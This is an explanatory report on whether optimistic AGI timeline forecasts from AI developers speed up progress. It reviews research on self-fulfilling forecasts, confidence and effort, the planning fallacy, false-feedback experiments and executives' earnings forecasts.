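# Do optimistic timeline forecasts by AI developers change how fast AI progresses?

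## How a forecast could change the result it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted result more likely or earlier because people believe the forecast or hear it announced. A self-defeating forecast makes the result less likely or later for the same reason. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and traffic grows.

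Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) might work in either way. They are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. According to the report, some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. The most recent large survey of experts had a median of 2047, though for the more demanding standard of machines that outperform humans at every task.

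Some people hold that optimistic forecasts help bring about the progress they predict, because they raise effort, attract money or lead many firms to prepare for the same moment. Others expect them to cause careless work, wasted capital or a public backlash. Sarma and colleagues state the favourable view: "Optimistic forecasts drive funding, attract talent, and signal regulatory urgency, which may accelerate development." Language models did the primary drafting of their report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report cites no study for the claim and does not test it, so the sentence is a fair statement of a common view, not a finding.

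Critics of the industry often agree with its supporters that forecasts attract investment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AI leaders keep investment and attention flowing by promising a transformed civilisation in a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check the promises. The paper bases this argument on its interpretation of the leaders' statements and doesn't estimate what investors would have done without the promises. Neither supporters nor critics have measured the effect on investment, and forecasts could also matter in other ways.

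### Forecasts, targets and promises

A forecast is optimistic if it predicts an earlier or better result than the evidence available at the time supported. An optimistic forecast can therefore still come true by luck. An early date from someone inside a company may not be optimistic if that person has seen test results that outsiders have not.

Overconfidence means overestimating one's ability or the precision of one's judgement. It often produces optimistic forecasts, but each can occur without the other. An executive who privately expects a product in three years but tells investors one year has made an optimistic forecast without being overconfident. An engineer who feels certain that the product will take 36 or 37 months, when the evidence allows anything from 24 to 48, is overconfident about precision but not biased towards an early date.

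A target is a result that an organisation commits to reaching, rather than one it expects. It becomes a public promise when the organisation announces that commitment to customers, investors or the public, who can hold a failure against it. Software managers constantly confuse expectations, targets and promises. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target. He defines an estimate as a prediction of time or cost, a target as a desirable objective, and a commitment as a promise to deliver (reproduced in university course slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2019).

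Identifying what sped up a project requires separating forecasts from targets and promises. A manager can set a 12-month target that nobody on the team believes they will meet, and the team may still speed up because its bonuses depend on the date. The target and the bonuses caused that speedup, since nobody forecast 12 months. A company head who names a year for AGI may be making a forecast, a target and a promise at once, and the wording alone rarely shows which of these influenced staff or investors.

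### Four routes

A forecast can act on progress through effort, investment, coordination or reaction.

A forecast can affect progress through effort, by changing how hard, how long or how carefully people work. The quantity and quality of work can move in opposite directions. A team that expects to finish soon may work longer hours but skip tests it would have run on a slower schedule.

A forecast can affect investment by changing how much money, staff and equipment the work receives. In AI, much of that equipment is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Extra money speeds up the work only if a lack of money was holding it back, and a mistaken forecast can direct money to the wrong approach, leaving less for a better one. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters of a technology with broad, ill-defined uses can revise the promise after a disappointment, while a narrowly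 defined technology such as insulin leaves them less room to do so. If so, a forecast with a date is a riskier way to raise money than a vague one, because people can check whether it came true once the date passes.

In the coordination route, several organisations hear the same forecast and plan for the same date. A chip designer, a memory manufacturer and a data-centre builder each lose money if they are ready two years before the others, so a date they all believe lets each start at the right time. Even a guess could work if each firm expects the others to act on it. Sarma and colleagues offer Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as an example of a forecast that firms turned into a shared plan. They also warn that AI laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may coincide.

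A forecast can change the pace of AI development when rivals, governments, funders or members of the public react to it by speeding the work up or holding it back. A government that believes AGI is two years away might subsidise its own industry or restrict the laboratories. Because the same forecast can prompt both kinds of reaction, evidence that it raised investment, for example, does not show whether it sped up the work overall.

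### Accuracy and effect are different questions

The effect of a forecast is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a project would take 18 months if nobody made a forecast. Its team forecasts 12 months, works harder because of the forecast, and finishes in 16. The forecast was four months too short, but it was self-fulfilling in the sense defined above because it led the team to finish two months sooner. If another team on an identical project forecasts 18 months and finishes in 18, its forecast is accurate but may have had no effect.

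Suppose a developer forecasts that a project will take 12 months, it takes 16, and it would have taken 18 without the optimistic forecast. The record shows that the forecast was wrong by four months, but not that it saved two. A history of missed deadlines is therefore weak evidence about whether optimism speeds up work. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people's predictions of their own completion times were too optimistic for a variety of academic and other tasks. This establishes a bias in the forecasts, but not whether the same people would have finished earlier, later or on the same day with realistic ones.

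*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for a forecast that pulls the outcome towards itself. If an event would otherwise have probability p and the published forecast is q, the probability after publication is αq + (1 − α)p, where α is a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the pull. The same weighted average fits the project if α is one third, since a third of 12 months plus two thirds of 18 months is 16 months. As long as α is below 1, a forecast is exactly right only if it equals what would have happened anyway, so a forecast that changes the date can't be exactly right.

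The paper has another formula for forecasts that undermine themselves. In this formula, an extreme forecast moves the probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The weight on one half is 4(q − 0.5)², where q is the forecast, so it is zero for a forecast of 50% and one for a forecast of certainty. If a candidate has an 80% chance of winning and forecasters publicly say 90%, the weight is 0.64 and the chance drops to 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 61%.

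Economists have argued for a century over whether a public forecast can be right when it affects the outcome it predicts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true even after it is published.

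Their proof shows that at least one such point exists, but there may be several. Suppose two teams would finish in 12 months and one team in 18, and funders will pay for a second team only if they believe the work will take 12 months. Forecasts of 12 and 18 months would then both come true. If the funders would have paid for only one team without a forecast, the 12-month forecast shortens the work by six months, while the 18-month forecast changes nothing. An accurate forecast can therefore have a large effect or none.

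An accurate forecast can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients at the end of life. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates short from long survivors at least as well as before, so it would pass a check of its accuracy.

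The same researchers prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and is therefore useless for choosing treatments. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of an outcome do have that outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of predictions that shape events and are perfectly calibrated, but explain none of the variation between cases.

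### How confidence changes effort

In a small model, overconfidence can make a person more likely to succeed and still leave them worse off. The person chooses an amount of effort, e. Their chance of success is b × e, where b is their ability, measured as the gain in that chance from each unit of effort. Success is worth 1 and effort subtracts e²/2, so the expected payoff is b × e − e²/2. A little more effort adds b per unit to the expected reward and subtracts e per unit, so the expected payoff is highest when e equals b.

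People act on the b that they believe in, while the true b decides how often they succeed. With a true b of 0.4, four different beliefs lead to these results:

| Believed b | Effort chosen | Chance the person expects | Actual chance | Cost of effort | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 8% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 16% | 16% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 24% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
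| 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Someone who believes that b is 0.6 expects to succeed 36% of the time but actually succeeds 24% of the time. That is still 1.5 times as often as someone with an accurate belief, who succeeds 16% of the time. The extra effort reduces the net payoff from 0.08 to 0.06. In general, the loss is half the square of the error in the belief, so small errors reduce the payoff very little, while the chance of success rises in direct proportion to the belief.

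The extra effort can help or harm other people, depending on how success affects them. If success benefits outsiders by 0.5 on top of the person's own 1, the total payoff is 0.16 under the accurate belief and 0.18 under the belief of 0.6, so the overconfidence helps on balance. If success harms outsiders by 0.5, the totals are 0 and −0.06. In this model, a forecast can speed up progress and still be bad for the forecaster, the public, or both.

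The model also assumes that hurried effort is as effective as careful effort. If hurrying lowered the overconfident person's true b from 0.4 to 0.25, effort of 0.6 would succeed 15% of the time, slightly less often than the accurate person succeeds with less effort. The example of the 18-month project has the same weakness, because skipping tests to save two months would delay the project by a month if the repairs took three.

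Optimism reduces effort when the goal is fixed and people underestimate how much work remains. Suppose a report needs 100 hours of work and is due in ten weeks. A writer who knows this works ten hours a week and finishes on time. A writer who thinks it needs only 60 hours works six hours a week and reaches the deadline with 40 hours of work left, unless they notice the error early enough to catch up. Being highly confident in one's own speed has the same effect, because a fast worker needs fewer hours to reach a given goal.

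*Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2018) describes an experiment by Vancouver and colleagues in which both tendencies appeared. Confidence made people more likely to take on a task but led them to spend less time on it once they had. Participants had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. They learned each square's size before it appeared and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip small squares, which they felt less able to hit, but when they did attempt one, they gave it more time than they gave a large one.

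Beck and Schmidt argue that giving a task less time when confident often makes sense, since the time saved is available for another task. In their study of people taking a mathematics test, confident people cut back most clearly when time was short. They warn that overconfident people may give a task too little time. An organisation with more projects than staff is in much the same position. If it believes one project is nearly finished, it could move people off that project too early.

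### Why correlation misleads

Even if the companies with the earliest forecasts make the fastest progress, their forecasts may have contributed nothing. People inside a company see results months before the public does, and good results lead them to forecast an early date and also speed up progress. Similarly, past success makes people optimistic and leaves them with money, experience and able colleagues, which help with the next project.

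Psychologists met this problem when they studied self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to perform a task. *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) pooled studies that followed the same people over time and found a correlation of 0.23 between self-efficacy and performance. But people who practise a task tend to improve and gain confidence together, and when Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for the steady trend over time, the correlation fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between past performance and self-efficacy was about 0.4, so causation seemed to run mostly from success to confidence.

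Individual experiments had similar results. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) reports two studies, one with classroom exams and the other with a computer task. In both, good performance preceded higher confidence, but higher confidence did not precede better performance. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) reports that people in an air-traffic-control exercise did worse when they felt surer of the task than when they felt less sure. These studies measured confidence in a task over repeated trials, which is quite different from a public forecast about an industry. They do show how easily confidence and performance can be positively correlated without confidence improving performance.

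*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that when a forecast follows mechanically from the facts behind it, records of facts, forecasts and outcomes cannot in general isolate the forecast's effect, however many records there are. For example, let X stand for how well the work is going, and let the outcome be 2X plus α times the forecast. If the forecast is always 3X, the outcome is (2 + 3α)X. An observer who sees an outcome of 5X, and does not already know that the facts contribute 2X, cannot tell whether the facts contributed 2X and the forecast 3X, or the facts contributed all 5X and the forecast nothing.

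### What would count as evidence

Random assignment makes forecasts independent of the facts, because chance decides who receives the optimistic one. *Finishing on time* (Buehler, Peetz and Griffin, 2010) reports four experiments that came close to the 18-month example. They used anchors, starting values that draw people's estimates up or down, to lead participants towards early or late forecasts of when they would finish a task. The forecasts changed finishing times for tasks completed in one continuous session, but not for tasks that needed several sessions. The 18-month example assumes that its optimistic team saves two months. Because such a project needs many sessions, these experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption on the effort route. They did not cover effects on investors, suppliers or governments.

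When researchers cannot assign forecasts at random, they may be able to compare similar organisations that face the same technical conditions but heard different forecasts or none. They also need a record of what each group then did. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a forecast of each pupil's chance of graduating on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the forecasts and did not systematically collect data on how schools responded. It would therefore be hard to trace a change in graduation rates to any particular response.

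Researchers could also look for something that changes how optimistic a forecast is but doesn't otherwise affect the result. A cut-off between two risk categories can do this. Pupils just above and just below it are almost alike, but their teachers receive different labels for them, so a gap in their later results would suggest that the label had an effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list forecasts with cut-offs like this, along with random variation in forecasts, among the conditions that make the effect of forecasts measurable. A new, more optimistic chief executive would be a poor test, because a new chief executive also changes budgets and staff.

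This effect is hard to test among AI companies because there are few of them, they hear one another's forecasts, and nobody assigns their forecast dates at random. The best evidence the public record is likely to provide is a case in which budgets, hiring or plans changed after a forecast, the people in charge gave the forecast as their reason, and no new technical result could explain the change equally well.

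## Experiments that made people more optimistic

Researchers have randomly assigned people taking tests or doing small tasks to hear either encouraging or discouraging forecasts. These experiments are relevant only to whether forecasts affect progress by changing how hard people work.

### False feedback and test scores

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, asked people online to guess the ages of strangers in five photographs, as practice for a longer test. Some participants were then told that, based on the practice round, they would probably get 70% of the real test right, and others were told 30%. In fact, a computer had picked the figure at random, and participants had got 52% of the practice questions right on average.

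The real test had ten photographs. A guess within three years of the true age counted as correct, and each correct answer gave a chance of a $50 bonus. The false feedback changed people's expectations by about 22 percentage points but barely changed their scores. The encouraged group scored 42.7% and the discouraged group 39.4%. With 102 test-takers, a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time even if the feedback had no effect.

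Trying harder may not help much with guessing ages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics questions, first online and then in person with students at Berkeley. They also ran a larger online version with a third group that received no feedback. In all four experiments, a separate set of observers learned how the groups had been formed and predicted their scores.

| Test | Score expected by encouraged / discouraged group | Actual score | Score predicted by observers |
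|---|---|---|---|
| Age guessing | 65.8% / 43.9% | 42.7% / 39.4% | 60.7% / 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 68.4% / 46.5% | 45.3% / 44.0% | 67.3% / 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 70.4% / 56.9% | 54.4% / 54.0% | 75.6% / 46.7% |
| Mathematics, online, with a no-feedback group | 64.1% / 48.4% | 38.4% / 45.0% | 64.7% / 50.1% |

In the last of these experiments, the discouraged group did best. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to chance in how participants were assigned to groups, because the discouraged group had also done slightly better in the practice round and the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for practice scores. The group without feedback scored 38.9%, almost the same as the encouraged group.

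The observers knew that the groups had been equal in ability, and in the age-guessing experiment they could win lottery tickets for accurate predictions. They still expected a gap of about 14 points. One possible reason was that they overestimated how much the feedback had changed people's expectations, so the researchers recruited 60 new observers and told them exactly what each group had expected to score. These observers also predicted a gap of 14 points.

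Optimism could still improve scores slightly, but these results don't fit a benefit as large as the observers expected. The published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 9 points for the age-guessing gap and roughly −5 to 8 for the first mathematics test.

The scores also give a rough idea of how much a forecast moves the result towards itself. In the age-guessing test, the two forecasts were 40 points apart and the scores 3.3 points apart, so the gap in scores was about 8% of the gap in forecasts. In the first mathematics test the figure was 3%. In the example of the 18-month project it was one third, about four times the figure for the age-guessing test. Test scores and completion dates differ, but the comparison suggests that one third would be a strong effect by the standard of these experiments.

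### Persistence and performance

People who persist longer at problems don't necessarily solve more of them. The mathematics test limited each question to 90 seconds. To let participants persist for longer, Tenney and colleagues ran another experiment with puzzles from *Where's Waldo?*, a children's book in which readers search crowded pictures for one small figure. Participants could search for as long as they liked or give up and move on.

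The 310 people who did the puzzles began by filling in two personality questionnaires and trying three practice pictures. The researchers then gave everyone the same invented score, 45.8. They told half that it meant they would beat 75% of the other test-takers, and told the rest that it meant they would finish in the bottom quarter.

The encouraged group spent 15.00 minutes on the 12 puzzles, significantly longer than the discouraged group's 12.44. The encouraged group found Waldo 5.57 times and the discouraged group 5.29 times, which was not a significant difference. Even if that small gap was real, the encouraged group spent 21% more time to find 5% more Waldos. They found about 22 an hour, compared with about 25 for the discouraged group. People probably find the easy figures quickly and spend any extra time on pictures they would otherwise have abandoned.

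The observers expected the encouraged group to find 8.14 Waldos, 34% more than the 6.08 they expected from the discouraged group. But they predicted that the encouraged group would search only slightly longer, 18.65 minutes against 17.07, and this difference was not significant. They seem to have believed that optimism would make people better at searching, but its clearest effect was to make them search longer.

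An earlier experiment by Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard (1990), which Tenney and colleagues describe, had a similar result. She gave 64 undergraduates false feedback about how well they did on a verbal task compared with their peers. The more confident students completed more problems but did not get more of them right.

Whether persistence speeds up a research project depends on what the extra work produces. If the simple effort model were right, and every unit of effort added equally to the chance of success, participants would have found about 21% more Waldos. Some research may come close to fitting this model, such as testing thousands of similar compounds that each have the same small chance of working. In other cases, the extra months go into an approach the team should have dropped, and optimism delays the switch to a better one.

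### Tasks in which effort pays

Economists have found more favourable results in tasks where effort matters more. In *The role of self-confidence in teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) gave participants either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz, which changed how able they believed they were. When the participants then worked in teams, overconfident people put in more effort and left less of the work to their teammates. Their teams earned more, mainly because of the overconfident people's own extra effort.

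In this task, effort and ability were complements, meaning that effort is worth more to an able person, and teammates' efforts reinforced each other. Someone who overestimates their ability in such a task also overestimates what their effort will achieve, and so has a reason to work harder. The result is compatible with the test scores because optimism can raise effort in both settings, but extra effort produces much more in a task built to reward it than in a test of judging ages.

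*Looking at the Bright Side* (Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) tested the effect of reducing optimism instead. Overconfident people received information that made their beliefs about their own productivity more accurate, and they then put in less effort. Replacing an optimistic forecast with a realistic one could also reduce effort, at least when the optimism was about how much each hour of work would achieve.

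Optimism can raise or lower motivation, depending on what people are optimistic about. In *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, Fischer and Sliwka (2018) separately raised people's confidence in what they already knew and in their ability to learn. Confidence in their ability to learn increased their motivation to learn, while confidence in their existing knowledge reduced it. People expect to gain more from studying if they think they can improve quickly, and less if they think they already know the material.

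A forecast that AGI is two years away could encourage either belief. Researchers might conclude that their methods are improving fast and each experiment is worth more than they had thought, or that the hardest problems are already solved. Fischer and Sliwka studied individual learners, so their result doesn't show which belief would be stronger in a laboratory, but it is a reason to doubt that every optimistic forecast would raise effort.

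Tenney, Logg and Moore acknowledge in a short summary for general readers that they may have happened to choose tests on which optimism makes no difference. They add that they chose those tests because they expected optimism to help.

### Forecasts of finishing dates

AI forecasts usually give a date, and people are poor at predicting when they will finish their own work. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know most similar projects have run late.

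In a 1994 study of the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they expected to submit. Each student gave a best estimate, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case estimate, which averaged 48.6 days. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so it understates the delay.

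Even so, the students who predicted earlier dates tended to finish earlier, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. This doesn't show that early predictions speed people up, since a student with only one chapter left to write would both predict an early date and finish early.

In 2010 experiments, Buehler and colleagues used anchors to shift people's predictions of when they would finish a task. The predictions affected finishing times only for tasks done in one sitting. According to the researchers, a prediction helps people start, but its influence fades over a long project with many stages.

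This account makes good sense for a short task. If someone predicts that they will file a form on Monday rather than Thursday, and so does it on Monday, they finish three days earlier. A thesis takes dozens of work sessions, and teaching, illness or another course can come between any two of them. A prediction may prompt the first session but have no effect on much later ones.

However, someone who starts a long project three days earlier should still finish three days earlier, unless they lose that time later. They may well lose it, since someone who is ahead of schedule can take a few days off. The gain may also survive but be too small to detect. Suppose finishing times for a long project typically vary by 20 days either side of the average. With 50 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of four days between the two averages, so a real gain of three days would be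 hard to see. The experiments on longer tasks therefore give more reason to doubt a large effect than a small one.

A reward for speed could make a prediction seem to affect how fast people work more than it does. In a thesis at Simon Fraser University, Heather MacDonald asked people to predict how long they would take to solve anagrams and offered some of them a prize for finishing quickly. She expected a strong desire to finish quickly to make their predictions more optimistic. If such a prize also made people work faster, an observer who didn't know about it might think they finished early because they were optimistic. Bonuses for meeting an early date could mislead an observer of a company in the same way.

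Deadlines seem to influence when people finish their work more than predictions do. In a classroom survey that Buehler and colleagues reported in 1994, students said they had finished about two thirds of their projects later than they expected, and about three quarters on the day of the deadline. Most of them evidently missed their own forecasts but met the dates other people had set. This is a correlation based on students' memories, but it fits the idea that a target with consequences can speed up work when a forecast alone would not.

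Optimistic forecasts also seem possible to correct. In another of the 1994 studies, the optimistic bias disappeared when researchers told people to connect their predictions with relevant past experience. If early predictions do little to speed up long projects, as the 2010 experiments suggest, a manager who made forecasts more realistic in this way could plan better without slowing the project much.

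Not every organisation has this bias. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article published by the Project Management Institute, compares forecasts with results for two sets of projects. One set showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, and its small time overruns were about the same for large and small projects. Students' errors in predicting when they will finish their theses are therefore an unreliable guide to how wrong a company's schedule will be.

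### After a missed date

An optimistic forecast for a long project is likely to be missed, which can discourage people. Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016), in *How Being Busy Can Increase Motivation and Reduce Task Completion Time*, asked some participants to think of a task they had meant to finish the previous week but hadn't, and others to think of a task they had only ever planned for the current week. Participants then rated their motivation to finish the task on a seven-point scale.

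The researchers also changed how busy people felt by asking half the participants to describe their week on a scale from "not busy at all" to "somewhat busy", and the other half on a scale from "somewhat busy" to "extremely busy". In the first group, motivation averaged 4.76 for overdue tasks and 5.37 for the others. In the second, it averaged 5.49 for overdue tasks and 5.03 for the others, though this reversal was only marginally significant. Wilcox and colleagues argue that busy people feel they are using their time well, so a missed deadline seems less of a failure.

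The evidence that busyness matters is stronger than the evidence that missing a deadline does harm. Researchers randomly chose which participants to make feel busy, but not which ones missed a deadline. The overdue tasks were different from the others, and people may have put them off because they disliked them.

Wilcox and colleagues also analysed 586,808 tasks that 28,806 people entered in a task-management app, and found that busy users finished overdue tasks sooner than less busy users. They cite an earlier study by Dilip Soman and Amar Cheema (2004), in which people who missed a deadline took longer than people who had never set one. That comparison could also be misleading, because slow workers are more likely to miss a deadline.

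If missing a date does slow people down, an early forecast could speed up work before the date and slow it afterwards. Suppose a forecast saves two weeks of work while people believe it, but the team loses three weeks to low morale if it misses the date. The forecast then slows the project on average whenever the chance of a miss is above two thirds. The thesis students missed their own best estimates about 70% of the time, and at that rate the average project would finish slightly later than without the forecast.

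The loss of motivation might be smaller inside an AI company. Its engineers usually have other work to do, and Wilcox and colleagues found no such loss among people who felt busy. An engineer may also care less about missing a date the chief executive gave to a newspaper than about missing one they chose themselves. But staff who have seen the same promise fail several times may not believe the next forecast, in which case it can't raise their effort.

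### From test-takers to organisations

Participants in the online tests earned less than a dollar, and some also had a chance of a bonus. They had little reason to work hard, so optimism had plenty of room to increase their effort. It has less room to do so among engineers who already work long hours and own shares whose value depends on the result. But engineers may care far more about a forecast that concerns years of their own work than the participants cared about guessing ages.

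Organisations might also find it harder to make people believe a forecast. The online participants knew almost nothing about their skill at the test and had little reason to doubt the feedback. Engineers can compare the chief executive's date with the state of their own code. Even in the mathematics experiments, the false feedback shifted the Berkeley students' expectations by only about 14 points, compared with 22 points in the first online version.

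The puzzles took about a quarter of an hour, whereas an AI system takes months or years to develop. Buehler and colleagues describe an effect that fades, so predicting a single distant date seems like a weak way to speed up such work. A manager could try to renew the effect by splitting the project into short tasks and asking for a prediction before each one. If predictions mainly help people start, this might work better than a forecast for the whole project, although the manager would also be setting a series of small targets.

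The tests also didn't measure whether optimism affects the decision to start. Everyone who signed up received the same questions, whatever they had been told to expect. In an organisation, a forecast can determine whether a project starts, and that may matter far more than a few points on a test. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism is useful if it gets people to try something and they succeed. If they fail, the organisation loses time and money that it could have spent on another project.

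Working with colleagues could strengthen or weaken the effect of optimism. The team experiment by Bruhin and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary workplace, and its result supports the view that optimism helps. But participants only chose how hard to work on a task that someone else had designed. They did not have to agree on a schedule, check each other's work or tell a superior that the plan was failing, each of which an optimistic forecast could make harder.

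People seem to understand that optimism suits some purposes better than others. Tenney and colleagues asked participants what a heart patient with a 70% chance of success should believe. When the patient needed motivation for rehabilitation, participants recommended believing the chance was 85%. When the patient had to plan for the period after surgery, they recommended an accurate belief. A patient might be hopeful while exercising and realistic while arranging their finances. A company that gives everybody the same date can't separate motivation from planning so easily. Engineers may work harder because they believe the date, while the finance department uses it to decide how many people to hire and how long the money has to last.

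## Company earnings forecasts and national growth forecasts

Executives of publicly traded companies often publish profit forecasts, which can soon be checked against the companies' accounts. Researchers can therefore use these forecasts to study optimism in organisations instead of among test-takers. Hilary, Hsu and colleagues (2016) argue in *The bright side of managerial over-optimism* that optimistic executives work harder, and that their extra work raises the company's profits and market value.

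### From past success to harder work

The study covers 9,163 forecasts from 1998 to 2010, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Hsu worked. The researchers counted how many times in the previous year a company's quarterly earnings had matched or beaten its executives' expectations. Executives with more of these successes then made more optimistic forecasts.

The researchers measured optimism partly by how far the executives' earnings forecast exceeded the consensus, which is the average forecast of the professional analysts who follow the company. They also analysed the wording of press releases and looked at chief executives' stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive counted as optimistic if they kept their options after the share price had risen more than 67% above that fixed price. A chief executive's salary and reputation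 already depend on the company, so keeping the options suggests that they expect the price to rise further.

Hilary and colleagues argue that this kind of optimism can develop even among people who reason sensibly. Choosing among options could produce it. Suppose an executive estimates the profit from five projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is too high or too low by chance, and the highest is more likely than the others to be too high. An executive with only one project doesn't have this problem. This explanation would fit two other findings that HKUST reports. Success increased optimism more among executives with greater freedom to make decisions, and less when market participants largely agreed about which actions would succeed.

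Executives may also just assume that good times will continue. Rice University's business school reports that even highly competent executives give past earnings too much weight in their forecasts, which can lead to poor investment and hiring decisions.

The researchers next linked optimism to effort, which they measured by looking for behaviour that helped the company but went against executives' personal interests. Optimistic executives took fewer personal trips and seemed more engaged in their comments on earnings calls. They were also more involved in seasoned equity offerings, which take up much of executives' time. In these offerings, a company already on the stock market sells new shares.

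*The Benefit of Seeing the Brightside*, from the McDonough School of Business, instead describes the trips as flights to holiday spots that chief executives take on the company plane after a run of successes. Only HKUST's version would make the trips evidence of effort, so they deserve less weight than the other measures.

Companies also did better after their executives had a run of successes, according to an earlier version of the study that Anderson quotes in *Look on the Bright Side*. In that version, which used forecasts from 1998 to 2008, companies with more recent successes had higher stock returns and a higher return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the company owns). Their return on assets stayed higher over the next four quarters.

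Hilary said in an interview for INSEAD Knowledge's *Think Positive for Higher Profits* that the benefit generally faded after about four quarters. Each success makes executives expect more, until they can no longer beat their own expectations.

Hilary illustrated the process with hypothetical numbers. A manager without the bias achieves 10, while an optimistic manager expects 20, works harder as a result, and achieves 15. In the earlier formula for a forecast that pulls the result towards itself, this is a weight of one half. The corresponding figure in Tenney and colleagues' age-guessing test was about 8%, so Hilary's example assumes a far stronger effect.

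### Whether the extra profit was genuine

Executives who have forecast high earnings may be tempted to meet the forecast through earnings management, which means using accounting choices or the timing of business decisions to change reported profit without improving the underlying business. Some earnings management uses accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs in a different period from the cash payment. For example, an executive might raise this quarter's profit by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. In real earnings management, executives change what the company does. They might cut research for a quarter, or offer discounts to customers who buy in March instead of April.

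HKUST reports that neither kind of earnings management changed with optimism. Hilary and colleagues conclude that the gains were genuine. They suggest that optimistic executives saw no need to manage earnings because they expected to reach their forecasts anyway.

This is a useful check on quality, because cutting research to meet a profit forecast is similar to skipping tests to meet a launch date. But the measures are based on unusual patterns in company accounts, so they could easily miss tired staff or a badly designed product, which might lower profits only years later.

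### Other explanations for the gain

Good news that outsiders have not heard could produce all three of Hilary's figures even if optimism did nothing to raise earnings. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 10. Its executives know about a new contract worth 5, and they add another 5 for no good reason. They forecast 20 and the company earns 15. The executives were too optimistic, but the company beat the analysts' forecast entirely because of the contract.

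Accounts of the study also differ on whether companies fell short of their managers' expectations. According to HKUST's summary, the improvement is smaller than the optimistic manager expects. *How a CEO's High-Octane Optimism Can Fuel Success*, a strategy+business article on the 2013 version, reports that companies often exceeded goals that had seemed out of reach. If they did, executives may have based some of their forecasts on better information than the analysts had, rather than on optimism.

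Executives can also create a run of successes by forecasting low. A chief executive who expects $1.00 a share but announces 90 cents will have a success whenever the quarter goes to plan. But forecasts rose relative to the consensus after a run of successes, and an executive who wanted easy targets would not raise them. Hilary and colleagues also tried six other definitions of success, such as an improvement in quarterly performance, and strategy+business reports that the results were consistent.

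These checks help less with reverse causation. A popular new product could bring a year of successes, make executives optimistic and keep profits high. The researchers controlled for company size, industry trends and managers' experience, among other factors, but none of these measures how popular a single product is. The benefit fades after about a year, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since competitors might take about that long to copy the product.

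The effort measures could help, because a popular product gives executives no obvious reason to cancel personal trips. But executives may talk more on earnings calls when they have good results to discuss, and companies often sell new shares when the price is high. These sales also raise money, which can improve results even if nobody works harder.

If executives did work harder, they may have done so because they had made a public promise. According to the University of Iowa (2016), missing an earnings forecast can significantly reduce a company's share price and make people doubt its chief executive's credibility. If executives worked harder because they feared those penalties, the earnings data show the effect of a target rather than of optimism. The university also reports that overconfident chief executives are more likely to publish forecasts, so companies that publish them may not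 be typical.

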